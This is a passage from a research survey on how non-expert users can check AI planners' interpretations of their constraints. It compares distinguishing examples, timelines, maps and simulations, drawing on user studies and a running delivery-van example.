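| Collect A, collect B, deliver A, deliver B | False | True | The intended rule | The misreading |

The planner's own output is often a poor example to show, and it can't reveal that an encoding is too strict. Suppose the volunteer meant "avoid the toll road if you can", but the encoding is "never use the toll road". Every plan the planner produces will stay off the toll road, so the volunteer will never see one that breaks a rule. To find the error, the system has to show a plan that the encoding forbids and ask the volunteer whether it would have been acceptable.

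Examples can also reveal a mistake that remains after a good conversation, such as the wrong formula in the sensor example from Fang and colleagues. Suppose the second sensor reading stays at 0.9 until the first one exceeds 0.2 at second 100, and then falls to 0.4 over the next 30 seconds. The user would accept this example because the reading falls by 0.5 at the right time, but it violates the formula because the second reading is above 0.5 during the first 30 seconds. This mismatch shows the error to someone who cannot read the formula.

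### How a system finds the plan to show

A general method for linear temporal logic comes from Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. Their example is close to the van. A user wants a robot to deliver each object before it picks up another, which in logic is G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), where X means "from the next moment". The user only ever sees traces, and the program does the rest:

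1. It lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the answers so far.
2. It takes one of the smallest as its working guess and picks a rival from the list.
3. It searches for a trace that one of the two allows and the other forbids. If no such trace exists, the two formulas mean the same thing, and the program drops the rival without asking anything.
4. If it finds one, the user accepts or rejects the trace, and the program deletes every formula that disagrees with the answer. When that includes the working guess, the rival takes its place.
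5. It repeats this until no remaining rival differs from the working guess.

At one point in the robot example, the working guess required only that a delivery come some time after each pickup. The program showed the trace "pick up, pick up, deliver", which fits this guess because the single delivery comes after both pickups. The user rejected the trace, and the correct rule replaced the guess. The whole run needed 16 answers.

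The program builds such a trace one moment at a time, rewriting both formulas after each moment so that they cover only the rest of the day. For example, the formulas might be "¬collect_B U deliver_A" and "◇ deliver_A". If the day starts with collecting B, the "until" formula can no longer come true, but a later delivery of A would still make the "eventually" formula true. The trace "collect B, deliver A" therefore separates them. The program tries shorter traces first, so it finds one of the shortest.

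The shortest trace that separates two readings can be a bad one to ask about. For the van rule, it is a day on which nothing happens. A van that never collects a parcel cannot break the intended rule, but it breaks the misreading, "deliver each parcel eventually". The volunteer would reject such a day because nobody gets a parcel, and the program would then discard the intended rule and keep the misreading. This happens because the volunteer judges the whole day, while the formula covers only one of the things that make a day acceptable. Roy and Huang's program can restrict its search to traces that are possible in a given setting. A planning system should also restrict the search to days that reach the goal, which here means delivering every parcel.

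### How many questions it takes

Suppose three points in the van request are unclear. The van may or may not be allowed to carry two parcels at once. "Finish by five" may cover only the last delivery or also the drive back to the depot. The toll road may be forbidden altogether, or allowed when the detour would make the van late. Each point has two readings, so the request has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings.

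Two yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most four readings, so any method needs at least three answers to tell eight apart in the worst case. Three are enough if each example tests one point and is acceptable under every reading of the others. To test the deadline, the system could show a day on which the van carries one parcel at a time, stays off the toll road, makes its last delivery at 4:50 and gets back to the depot at 5:10. The volunteer's answer then depends only on how they read the deadline, and it cuts the eight readings to four.

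When an example breaks several rules at once, the volunteer's answer can remove as little as one reading. If the van also carried two parcels and took the toll road to save time, only the most permissive of the eight readings would allow the day's plan. A "no" would remove that reading and leave seven. A volunteer who had the strictest reading in mind could answer seven such questions, each removing a single reading. Roy and Huang prove that, after any initial examples, their method needs at most N − 1 answers to separate N different readings, because every answer removes at least one.

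Roy and Huang also tried picking rivals so that each question would divide the remaining formulas as evenly as possible. When the program went on to compare every rival, this lowered the average only from 16.2 answers to 15.7. Each run began with ten random traces, which had probably already removed most of the candidate formulas.

### Tests with a simulated user

Roy and Huang tested 36 target rules, running each one five times. For 20 of the rules, the program could show any sequence of events, possible or not ("free" traces). The other 16 belonged to four small simulated worlds, such as a taxi on a grid and a room with a locked door, where the program showed only sequences that could happen ("feasible" traces). When the program compared every rival, it found a correct formula in all 180 runs, after an average of 16.2 answers with free traces and 12.5 with feasible ones. Both averages include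 the ten random traces at the start. Larger formulas needed more answers, with an average of 20.9 for the largest and 32 in the worst run.

Users give fewer answers when they see only feasible traces, because rules that differ only on impossible traces count as the same. In the taxi world, for instance, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver them" are equivalent, since the taxi cannot deliver someone it hasn't picked up.

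In these tests, Roy and Huang simulated the user with a program that evaluated the target formula, so every answer was correct. They leave a study with people to future work. The averages show how many correct answers the method needs, but a volunteer might get bored or make a mistake before giving that many.

The results support choosing examples on purpose instead of at random. Roy and Huang also tested a shortcut that compared the working guess with only three alternatives at a time. In the simulated worlds, it stopped at a wrong rule in 135 of 320 runs. Showing 60 random feasible traces exposed only three of those errors, and showing 300 exposed 21. The undetected wrong rules gave different answers from the right ones on at most 0.2% of random traces, so the errors would rarely matter on a random day. They could still matter at particular times, as the van's missing deadline does in the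 week before Christmas.

Rejecting a trace doesn't show what is wrong with it, so the program can also ask the user a follow-up question, such as "Do any events happen in the wrong order?" It can use the answer to decide which rival formulas to compare first, or to rule some out.

| Hints | Free traces: rules found, average answers | Feasible traces: rules found, average answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 100, 16.2 | 80 of 80, 12.5 |
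| Correct, used to narrow the list | 100 of 100, 14.6 | 80 of 80, 10.5 |
| Incorrect, used only to order rivals | 100 of 100, 15.7 | 80 of 80, 12.6 |
| Incorrect, used to narrow the list | 74 of 100, 13.7 | 43 of 80, 8.8 |

Correct hints save the user about two answers, but an incorrect hint used to narrow the list of candidate rules can permanently exclude the right one. For a lay user, the saving hardly seems worth the risk, and it is safer to use hints to order the candidates. The program can also ask for a more detailed hint, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery", which must then be translated into logic. Roy and Huang assume this translation is correct, which brings back the problem the examples were meant to solve, that of checking whether the program understood the user.

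### How real people do

The most encouraging evidence with lay users comes from database queries. In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) gave non-programmers a question in English for which a language model had written several candidate queries. The system searched for a simple input on which the queries tended to give different outputs, and participants picked the output they thought was right. Their choices identified the correct query 75% of the time, which matched the accuracy of the experts who had labelled the data, and exposed many subtle errors in the experts' labels. However, a quarter of the participants' labels were still wrong, and database questions are seldom about the order of events.

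In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) had 15 programmers look for the one correct program among five suggestions. Participants who saw only the suggestions got 40% of the tasks right. In another condition, participants first judged whether two example outputs were correct, and the system removed suggestions that conflicted with those judgments. They got 84% right and reported less mental effort. When participants had to supply the outputs themselves, they got 64% right, which was not significantly better than having no examples.

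One task in that study shows that supplying an answer is harder than judging one. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 approved it, but half of those who had to fill in the answer wrote 3. A planning system should therefore probably show the volunteer a complete day to accept or reject, rather than ask the volunteer to write one. But approving a correct answer is easier than rejecting a wrong one, and Fakhoury and colleagues note that the same people might also have approved 3 if the system had proposed it.

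Home automation is closer to planning, because its rules concern events and conditions. In *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), 107 people compared sets of rules such as "if Alice falls asleep, lock the front door". Each person used one of five displays for six tasks. Two displays showed the rules, one with differences in the text highlighted. Another listed what was always or never true under each set of rules. The remaining two showed situations in which the outcomes differed. In one such situation, someone unlocks the front door while Alice is asleep during the day, and one set of rules leaves the door unlocked while the other keeps it locked.

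Participants averaged 2.9 correct answers out of six. Those who saw differences in outcomes did significantly better overall than those given any other display. The advantage came from long, complicated sets of rules, since reading the rules worked about as well on short ones. This suggests that the van volunteer will need distinguishing examples for several interacting rules, but may not for a single simple rule.

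Participants with the better displays were no more confident than the others, so a system can't rely on users to notice when they have misunderstood. Some participants misread an empty list of "always" and "never" statements. A few concluded that the two programs were the same, and others thought the display was broken.

One of the outcome displays is a form. The user reads about a situation, picks the outcomes they want from a list, and sees how often each set of rules would produce them. The form helped more than the flowchart version when people had to choose among 27 sets of rules. A similar comparison could also work for preferences, which are hard to express as a yes or no. Whether the toll road is acceptable depends on how much longer the detour would take, and a single plan doesn't show that. The volunteer can answer more easily when comparing two plans side by side, one that uses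 the toll road and arrives at 4:40 and another that avoids it and arrives at 5:20.

In all three studies, the researchers supplied the goal. A volunteer judging a plan for their own van knows what the request was for, which helps, but may never have decided whether "finish by five" includes the drive back. An example can usefully prompt them to decide, but their answer is then a new decision rather than evidence of what they meant earlier.

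More recent work has mostly replaced the person with a program. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a system that narrows the readings of a sentence about a program to two, finds a concrete case on which they disagree, and keeps the reading that fits the answer. In its experiments, an automatic oracle that knows the correct formula gives the answers. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) tests clarifying questions on 189 programming tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 playing the developer who answers them. Lahiri likewise says that the early evidence on turning intentions into formal specifications comes mainly from benchmark problems. The methods for finding examples have improved since Zhao and colleagues' study, but the evidence that lay users can judge those examples has grown much less.

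### When the right reading is not among the candidates

By answering questions, a user can only choose among the readings that the system has generated. In Fakhoury and colleagues' tests with a simulated user, 100 attempts by GPT-4-32k, a model now several generations old, included at least one correct program for 87% of the tasks in one set of programming tasks. After five questions, the top-ranked program was correct for 84% of the tasks, up from 67% with no questions. More questions could not have raised this above 87%.

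Roy and Huang's program lists all formulas up to a given size, so it includes readings that no language model would produce, but the list grows quickly. The robot rule has size 7, counting each operator and event (a negated event counts as one). For targets of that size, the program generated up to 5.1 million formulas in about eight seconds. Raising the size limit one more step took 70 seconds and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory in the single run they tried. The van rule with two named parcels has size 13, which is far too large for this method. The volunteer's system would have to describe events more generally, as "a parcel" instead of "parcel A", or start from a shorter list.

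A language model can supply that shorter list by translating the request several times. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) then sorts the translations by which ones imply which. If the van is back at the depot by five with every parcel delivered, then the last delivery also happened by five, so the depot reading is stronger. The system can then look for a day that the weaker reading allows and the stronger one forbids. Like ClarifySTL, though, this approach misses any mistake that all the translations share.

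The vocabulary of events can also exclude the right reading. *CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) describes an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and learns rules such as "sleep at night". It stores each rule as a finite automaton, a diagram of states that accepts some sequences of events and rejects others. For each instruction, the agent selects relevant events from a set of 1,429 symbols. If it leaves out an event that the instruction depends on, it can lose part of the instruction and still pass its own checks. Chen and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

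If the van software has no event for "after five", none of its candidate rules can contain a deadline. A volunteer who sees only "collect A, deliver A, collect B, deliver B" can't object to a late finish. The system should therefore show clock times, roads and parcel contents even when no rule mentions them, so that the volunteer can notice problems such as a late finish or frozen food arriving last.

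But a volunteer who notices the frozen food can cause the program to choose the wrong reading. Suppose the program shows the day that ends with a delivery at 4:50 and a return at 5:10, and the volunteer rejects it because the frozen food has spent all afternoon in the van. The program would then require the van to be back by five. To avoid this, it should ask what is wrong with a rejected plan before it deletes either reading.

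### When an answer is wrong

Roy and Huang's method and the one Fakhoury and colleagues tested both delete every candidate that conflicts with an answer. A single wrong answer therefore deletes the right reading, and later correct answers cannot restore it. If a volunteer answers each question correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all the answers right is 44% for 16 questions and 86% for three. This is a strong reason to begin with a few plausible readings of the request instead of millions of formulas.

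Experience with CEDAR supports the same conclusion. A person can correct the agent by giving it a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that the agent's current version of the rule misclassifies, along with the correct classification. "Sleep at night" took eight counterexamples, "mine minerals only at night" took five, and "stay in the windswept forest" took four. These numbers are manageable, but one of the authors, who knew how the system worked, supplied all the counterexamples. Finding a counterexample also takes more skill than accepting or rejecting a plan the system has chosen.

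CEDAR's learning method tolerates some wrong answers from the language model, but it gives counterexamples priority over the model's answers. Chen and colleagues warn that the agent can therefore learn the wrong rule from an incorrect counterexample. They also point out that the person and the language model may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, and then neither corrects the other.

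Long or awkward examples make wrong answers more likely. Fakhoury and colleagues mention a test that requires knowing the 100th prime number, which few people could work out in a reasonable time. The volunteer would find it similarly hard to judge a twelve-stop day that differs from an acceptable one in a single collection, and an example with two parcels would be enough to check the same point.

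Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a question, since a guess does more harm than no answer. A system could also test each important point twice, using plans for different days, before it rules out a reading. If the volunteer accepts a return at 5:10 in one plan and rejects it in another, the system should ask about the deadline again.

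## Watching the plan in a preview or simulation

Users can also check a plan by watching a preview before anyone carries it out. A preview can be any display of the plan, from a list of steps to a physics simulation. It shows the plan that is about to go ahead, so any fault the user finds is a real one. But unlike a distinguishing example, the plan may fit several readings of the user's constraints, so the preview may not show which one the planner used. Even if a misreading did change the plan, users won't see the change if the display leaves out that detail.

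### The van's day as a list, a timeline and a map

Suppose it is the week before Christmas and the software has got all three of the van volunteer's constraints wrong. It encoded the parcel rule as "deliver each parcel eventually", it lost the deadline, and its road map does not mark tolls. The afternoon's plan begins like this:

1. Collect parcel A from Mill Lane.
2. Collect parcel B from Station Road.
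3. Deliver parcel A to the hospital.
4. Deliver parcel B to the school.

A list shows order well. If the list is short, the volunteer can spot the broken parcel rule from two "collect" lines in a row. In a list of 40 stops, the van might collect B ten lines after A and deliver A five lines after that, so the volunteer would have to keep track of what is on board. The list doesn't show that the last delivery is at 5:40 or that the van takes the toll road to Station Road.

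A timeline with clock times makes the late finish obvious. It also makes the parcel rule easy to check if each bar represents a parcel, from collection to delivery, because overlapping bars mean that two parcels are on board together. If each bar represents a stop, the volunteer still has to work out the van's load. Parcel bars might also remind the volunteer of a constraint they never stated. For example, if a bar labelled "frozen food" runs from one o'clock to half past four, they may realise that the food could thaw in the van.

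A map is the best of the three for checking the toll road constraint. The volunteer knows which road has a toll, even if the software has no record of it, and can see whether the route follows that road. An encoding that is too strict, such as "never use the toll road", may appear as a long loop around the town. But a map shows the order of stops poorly because the route lines cross after a few stops, and it shows no times unless they are labeled.

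These displays complement each other, so a system could reasonably offer more than one. Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021) tested a combination in *VizXP*, using a delivery problem with trucks, planes and a package. Participants first learned a deliberately wrong version of the problem. Some learned that planes could fly between any two places, when they could only use hubs, and others learned the wrong starting place for the package. After participants made a plan, the system explained the mistake. One group read a text explanation. The other also saw a map-like view with moving icons and a row of steps showing each step's preconditions, with wrong or missing ones coloured.

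The group with pictures answered an average of 5.4 of seven comprehension questions correctly, compared with 4.8 for the text group (p = 0.022). More of them also corrected their plans (70% compared with 63%), but that difference was not significant among the 169 people analysed. The result supports using pictures to explain a known error. VizXP could colour the faulty step because the researchers had supplied the correct version of the problem, and a planner has no such version of the volunteer's request.

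### Robot motion and ERUPT

A list or map can't show some things about a robot's plan, such as whether an arm will pass too close to a lamp. *ERUPT* (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit for checking this with a headset, which shows either an artificial scene (virtual reality) or a virtual robot added to the user's view of the real room (augmented reality).

The user first sets up the obstacles. They can add simple shapes and stretch them to size, or load the boxes that the headset draws around furniture when it scans the room. They then drag the virtual robot's hand to its start and goal positions, choose a planning algorithm, and send the request to MoveIt, a widely used planning framework for robot arms. If MoveIt finds a path, the user watches the virtual robot move along it. If the path looks right, they press a button and the physical robot follows it.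 If not, they can move an obstacle or change the goal and plan again.

From this preview, a user can judge how close the arm comes to each object along its path. On a flat screen, they might have to rotate the scene through many angles to do the same. Augmented reality should also help users notice collisions with objects missing from the planner's model. If nobody has added the lamp to the model, a screen that draws only the model will not show it, but someone standing in the room would see the virtual arm pass through the real lamp.

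ERUPT's preview covers one movement between two positions. It can show that an arm will reach a shelf without hitting anything, but not whether the user wanted the plates on the shelf before the cups. ERUPT also avoids misreading sentences, because the user sets the goal by moving the virtual robot instead of describing the goal in words. Ngui and colleagues evaluated ERUPT by measuring frame rates and delays. It is plausible that people notice a dangerous path more reliably in a headset, but these measurements don't test that.

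### Physics simulation and SHRIMP

An animated path shows where a robot will move. A physics simulation also calculates what happens to the objects it touches, which may slide, fall or tip over. Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SHRIMP*, combine such a simulation with requests in ordinary language. Their system, also from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, controls two robot arms at a table, and a user works with it as follows:

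1. A camera locates the objects on the table, and the software copies them into a simulation of the same two arms.
2. The user types a task, such as clearing the table by putting everything in the box.
3. A language model, GPT-5.1, receives the request, the positions of the objects and a list of available actions, and writes a plan.
4. The simulated robot carries out the plan. Afterwards the user can select any step and watch it on its own.
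5. The user can rewrite the request, add or reorder steps, or change the numbers in a step. A red arrow in the simulation marks the position they are editing. A history keeps the earlier plans, so the user can go back to one.
6. When the user is satisfied, the physical robot carries out the plan.

A high-level step in the plan, such as "pick and place the cup", breaks down into nine low-level steps that move the arms to given positions and close and open the gripper. Before the simulation starts, the software checks that the gripper is near enough to grasp the object, that the two arms stay apart, and that neither arm hits anything on the way. If any check fails, the software changes the plan. These checks concern what is physically possible, so a plan that puts the cup on the wrong side of the bowl can pass all three.

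Schroder and colleagues print two of the participants' plans in full, and these show what each level reveals. One person asked for the cup "next to the bowl in the upper left side of the bowl". The high-level step names the cup and the arm but, in the simpler version of the display, not the destination. The low-level steps give coordinates that put the cup 4 centimetres from the bowl's centre along one axis and 18 centimetres along the other, almost in line with the bowl instead of diagonal to it. Few users would work this out from the numbers, but anyone watching the simulation can see where the cup ends up and decide whether it counts as "upper left".

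The other participant asked the robot to empty two cups into a bowl and put each one back upright. In the plan, the gripper releases the first cup about 8 centimetres above the height where it picked it up, and the second about 2 centimetres above. Both steps are listed as "release". An animation of the arms alone would show the gripper opening a little high, but not whether the first cup would land upright. To check that, the user needs a simulation that includes the fall. Even a simulation that looks accurate can differ from what happens on the real table.

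| Form of preview | What it makes easy to see | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| List of steps | Two collections in a row | A late finish, the roads the van takes |
| Timeline or calendar | A late finish, two parcels on board together | The route |
| Map | The toll road, a long detour | The order of stops, the time of each |
| Animated robot motion | An arm that passes too close to something in the model | Objects that fall or tip over, anything missing from the model |
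| Augmented reality | An arm that passes through something in the real room | Whether the movement belongs in the larger task |
| Physics simulation | A cup that lands on its side | Rules about situations that don't arise in this run |

This comparison is based on what each display contains. It doesn't measure how often people notice the fault, which depends on whether they look in the right place at the right moment.

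### What the SHRIMP study measured

Schroder and colleagues recruited 35 people and gave each one of three tasks: setting a table, pouring two cups into a bowl, or clearing a table into a box. Each participant did the task once with each of three versions of the system, in varying order, and had up to ten minutes to plan each time.

The full version had all the features above. A second version showed only the high-level steps, which users could not edit or play one at a time. The third showed no plan. The two reduced versions imitate existing robot systems built on language models, some of which show a short list of steps before acting while others show nothing. Users of either reduced version could still change the plan by rewriting their request.

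| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived control (1 to 5) | 3.50 with the full version, 3.15 with no plan shown (p = 0.007) |
| Transparency, or how well people felt they understood the robot (1 to 7) | 4.77 with the full version, 4.34 with no plan shown (p = 0.026) |
| Workload (higher is more demanding) | 37.9 with the full version, 29.9 with high-level steps only (p = 0.002) |
| Usability | No significant difference, and below average for all three versions |
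| Task success (0 to 3 subtasks) | No significant difference |
| Average number of plan revisions | 6.9 with the full version, 3.8 with high-level steps only, 3.7 with no plan shown |
| Average number of simulation runs | 7.6 with the full version, 4.3 with high-level steps only, 4.7 with no plan shown |

People felt more in control and better informed with the full version, but they didn't complete significantly more of the task. A sample of 35 could easily miss a modest improvement. Still, the study found improvements only in how people felt, and a user can feel well informed about a plan that contains a misread constraint.

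The study also can't show what simulation contributes, because all three versions included it. Participants who saw no written plan watched the simulated robot nearly five times on average. The closest evidence of a benefit is that three participants said the simulation made it quicker to try out changes.

The version with only high-level steps did not score significantly better on control or transparency than the version with no plan, or significantly worse than the full version. Schroder and colleagues conclude that people need both to see the detailed plan and to interact with it. They may be right, but the full version added low-level steps, step-by-step playback and editing all at once, and any one of these could account for most of the difference. The finding is discouraging for systems that ask users to approve a short list of steps, since such a list did not clearly make people feel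 better informed than the simulation alone did.

One participant valued the list of steps because it showed where the system had understood the task differently from what they had typed. Nineteen people said that seeing the steps helped them understand the plan. A count of the misplaced cups and spoons that people overlooked would have been more informative, but the study's closest measure is task success, which doesn't separate overlooked errors from ones that people saw but couldn't fix in ten minutes.

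Six participants also found that similar requests produced different plans. At the end, one still didn't understand why the same prompt had worked in the first trial and failed in the other two. An approval should therefore apply to the plan the user watched, not to the wording that produced it. If the van volunteer approves Monday's route and types the same sentence on Tuesday, the volunteer still needs to check Tuesday's plan.

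### Simulators for household rules

Home automation gives more direct evidence of how lay users understand a simulation. Each household rule looks simple, but one rule can trigger another. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) presents EUDebug, which compares each new rule with the user's existing rules and warns of loops, contradictory actions and duplicated actions. The user can then step through the chain of rules behind the warning.

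Fifteen students with no programming experience entered 12 rules that the researchers had written, which led to five warnings. One warning involved a chain of rules in which leaving work locks the office door, locking the door switches on a camera, and switching on the camera unlocks the door. All 15 students rejected the last of these rules, but four of them gave a reason that had nothing to do with the chain, such as wanting the door to stay closed. They had looked only at the rule in front of them and happened to reach the right decision. A user can also be right to reject a previewed plan without having noticed what is wrong with it.

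The hardest problem was a loop in which a new photo on a phone goes to Dropbox, from there to Facebook, and from Facebook back to the phone. Of the seven students who played the simulation, five explained the problem correctly, compared with four of the eight who read only the warning. Two people who got it wrong thought the photo would appear on Facebook twice, but the rules would keep posting it forever. Across all five problems, an average of 84% of explanations were correct with the simulation and 78% without it.

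That is weak evidence for the simulation, because the students chose whether to open it and the difference for the loop is only one person. Their reasons for finding it useful are more helpful to a designer. In 13 of the 28 cases where students used it, they said it let them see all the steps. In five cases it reminded them of a rule they had entered and forgotten, which would matter more in a home where people had written the rules months before.

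EUDebug's warnings would not catch most misread constraints, because the tool looks for rules that clash with each other. A single rule can differ from what the user meant without clashing with any other rule. The students also copied their rules from paper, so they had no intentions of their own for the tool to misread.

Other simulators, such as the one in *Supporting End-User Debugging of Trigger-Action Rules for IoT Applications* (Manca, Paternò and colleagues, 2019), let users set the conditions in the home and see which rules would run and which would conflict. *FORTNIoT* (Coppers, Vanacken and Luyten) instead uses events such as sunset to predict what the rules will do in the near future. *An Approach to Explainable Automations in Daily Environments* argues that such tools need to cover uncommon situations as well as everyday ones.

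This idea would help the van volunteer a lot, since the missing deadline changes the plan only on busy days. If the volunteer could enter the parcels for a busy December day in October and preview the plan, they would see it run past five and could catch the mistake two months before it mattered. The volunteer would have to think of trying a busy day, or the software could suggest one.

In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) had 30 people control a simulated three-dimensional house with rules that were nearly right. One set of rules, for instance, kept a room bright but sometimes opened the shade while people were asleep. Participants saw the rules work both well and badly, then tried to find and fix the fault.

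Watching was not always enough to find the fault. Ten of the participants had no special tools and did five tasks each. In at least nine of these 50 sessions, they failed to identify which event was wrong or missing, and in at least five they missed the circumstances in which it went wrong. Some did not notice that a blind had opened during sleeping hours, and some did not realise that another fault occurred only at weekends. None of the sessions with these failures ended with a completely correct repair. Unlike a volunteer glancing at tomorrow's deliveries, the participants knew they were looking for a fault.

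The other 20 participants had software that suggested repairs and previewed how the recorded days would have gone under each one. The preview included every related device and sensor because Zhang and colleagues expected more detail to be more useful. Participants consulted it in only nine of 100 sessions, although the researchers had explained it in a tutorial.

A different display seems to have worked better. Ten of these participants had to mark on a timeline the moments when something had gone wrong, and they showed fewer signs of overlooking the event or its circumstances. They also took about 11 minutes per task, compared with five for the group without tools. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the improvement came from reading the history closely. If so, a planning system could ask the volunteer to point to the moment when the van finishes work, instead of showing the whole day and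 relying on them to check the end.

### Choices for a designer

The level of detail has more evidence behind it than the other choices, but the evidence is mixed. The detailed, editable plan in SHRIMP made people feel more in control but increased their workload. The increase was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest task, where one participant found the details unnecessary because the positions were already right. Zhang and colleagues' participants also mostly ignored the preview. Together, these findings support a short plan that users can expand where they want more detail. For the van, the short version should still include the finishing time and the roads, because the volunteer won't open a step to look for a problem they don't suspect.

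Playback speed matters more for the van than for a robot at a table. At 100 times normal speed, an eight-hour day lasts just under five minutes, and six minutes on the toll road go by in less than four seconds. At a constant speed, the volunteer therefore spends most of the preview watching ordinary driving. Jumping from stop to stop and slowing down wherever a constraint applies seems reasonable, but this is only a suggestion, because neither the SHRIMP study nor the EUDebug study compared speeds. The students who explained the photo loop provide a little support for step-by-step playback. SHRIMP combined it with editing, so that study can't show its separate effect.

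VizXP offers some support for marking where each constraint applies, although it combined its coloured marks with icons and a map. The marks could also reveal a constraint applied to the wrong part of the plan. Suppose the volunteer wants the last delivery made by 5 p.m., but the encoding applies that deadline to the last collection. The label "by 5 p.m." would then appear on the last collection, and the delivery at 5:20 would have no label. The volunteer might well notice the mistake.

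But the marks come from the encoding, so a constraint that was left out of it gets no mark. As with a read-back, it would probably help to list the phrases of the request and show the matching stop next to each, though this is also untested. If "finish by five" had been dropped, the user would see that phrase with no stop next to it.

Near-violations are places where the plan obeys a constraint with little to spare. For a deadline, the margin is easy to calculate:

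margin = deadline − finishing time

If the encoding counts the last delivery as the finish and the van makes that delivery at 4:50, the margin is ten minutes. A negative margin means the plan breaks the rule. For a robot that must always stay 10 centimetres from a vase, the margin is the smallest distance between them along the robot's path, minus 10 centimetres. Users of ERUPT have to estimate this distance by eye, but software could mark the closest point and print the distance.

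Showing the margin by which a plan meets a constraint can reveal a misreading even when the plan obeys every rule in the encoding. For example, "Ten minutes to spare: last delivery at 4:50" shows that the software applied the deadline to the last delivery. A volunteer who meant "finish by five" to include the return to the depot would object, but a tick next to the rule would hide the difference.

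The case for showing margins rests on reasoning like this, not on a user test. Margins also don't suit every rule. A rule that the van must deliver parcel A before collecting parcel B is either met or broken, and a gap of one minute between the two doesn't make the plan nearly wrong. If the software warned about every tight connection in a busy day, the volunteer would probably stop reading the warnings. The software also can't show a margin for a deadline that the encoding omits.

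## What a simulated plan cannot show

The ticks, labels and margins in a preview usually come from the same encoding of the user's constraints as the plan. If that encoding is wrong, the preview can match the plan perfectly while both differ from what the user meant. Better graphics would not fix this or several other limits on what a preview can show.

### When the plan and the preview share a mistake

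Suppose the encoding applies the van volunteer's deadline to the last collection instead of the last delivery. The planner schedules that collection for 4:40 and the last delivery for 5:20. The preview software checks the plan against the encoded rule and puts a green tick beside the volunteer's own words, "Finish by five". This is worse than showing no tick, because it discourages the volunteer from checking the time of the last delivery.

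In VeriPlan, GPT-4 writes the formulas, the read-back and the formal version of the plan. If it takes "finish" to mean the last collection, it could make the same mistake in all three. The user would then see three results that agree because they repeat the same interpretation. A tick also gives people another reason to assume the machine is intelligent. One of Lee and colleagues' participants said this assumption might have led them to accept a wrong answer from the version with no checks if they had been less attentive.

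The best remedy is to show facts taken directly from the schedule, without applying the encoded rules to them. A line such as "Last collection 4:40, last delivery 5:20, back at the depot 5:35" stays correct even if the deadline rule is wrong or missing. Before showing the preview, the software could also ask the volunteer when they expect the van to be back. If they type "about half past four" and the schedule has 5:35, the software can point out the difference even without a deadline rule.

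A second translation by a different language model can also help, but comparing the two misses any mistake they share. Shared mistakes are probably more common than they would be if the models' errors were independent, because the second model is likely to misread the same wording as the first. With independent errors, two models that each misread one constraint in ten would both misread the same constraint only once in a hundred. The user's own expectation is a more independent check.

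### Conditions outside the model

A simulated plan can only break rules about things that the simulation includes. Suppose one of the parcels is for a school that locks its gate at noon. If the software has no record of opening hours, the preview shows the van arriving at 12:40, dropping off the parcel and driving on. Likewise, if a dinner-party planner has no record of allergies, its simulation shows no problem with serving cheesecake to every guest.

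A condition missing from a system's model can also stop the system from asking a useful question. Roy and Huang's program drops a reading without asking the user if no possible trace separates it from the current one. This is safe only if the program's model of the world is accurate. In a model where the gate never closes, "deliver to the school" and "deliver to the school while the gate is open" permit deliveries on the same days, so the program would treat them as one rule and the volunteer would never get a question about the gate.

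The professionals who tried U-Define ran into this problem with their own work. An interior designer was surprised that the system set aside a full week for installing a toilet, which usually takes a day. Four of the six professionals told Lee they didn't know how much background knowledge to supply. They had assumed the system would have their profession's ordinary knowledge, and it often didn't. Four of the six ended up simplifying their tasks and constraints.

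The toilet was a fairly lucky case because the plan displayed a duration that the designer knew was wrong. The volunteer will notice the problem with the school delivery only if they see the arrival time and remember the gate. This is another reason for a preview to include times and other details that no rule mentions.

Lee suggests that software should highlight suspicious durations and ask about terms that may have a special meaning. Five of the professionals wanted templates for the rules they use repeatedly, and two wanted to import constraints from tools such as Excel. For the van, importing a customer list with opening hours would add the gate to the model. The study didn't test any of these ideas, and they only help with conditions that somebody has already written down.

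For the rest, the software could list its assumptions next to the preview, for example "Every address accepts deliveries all day" and "No parcel needs to stay cold". The volunteer may find it easier to recognise a false statement than to remember a missing rule. The list contains only assumptions the designers thought of, so it also makes sense to show the plan to someone with different knowledge, such as the driver, who may have found the gate locked before.

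### How many clean previews are enough

If one preview looks right, the user might check a few more days to be safe. A short calculation shows how much reassurance this gives. Let *e* be the share of situations in which a misread constraint would visibly spoil the plan. A preview of one randomly chosen situation then looks right with probability 1 − *e*. If the previews are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the chance that *n* previews all look right despite the misreading is

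(1 − *e*)ⁿ

Suppose the missing deadline makes the van late on one day in 20, so *e* is 5%. Three previews would all look right 86% of the time, and ten would all look right 60% of the time. To bring the chance below 5%, the volunteer needs the smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ is less than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

*n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

so the volunteer needs 59 clean previews. Rarer faults need many more:

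| How often the misreading would show | Clean previews needed to bring the chance of missing it below 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 day in 2 | 5 |
| 1 day in 5 | 14 |
| 1 day in 10 | 29 |
| 1 day in 20 | 59 |
| 1 day in 50 | 149 |
| 1 day in 100 | 299 |
| 1 day in 500 | 1,497 |

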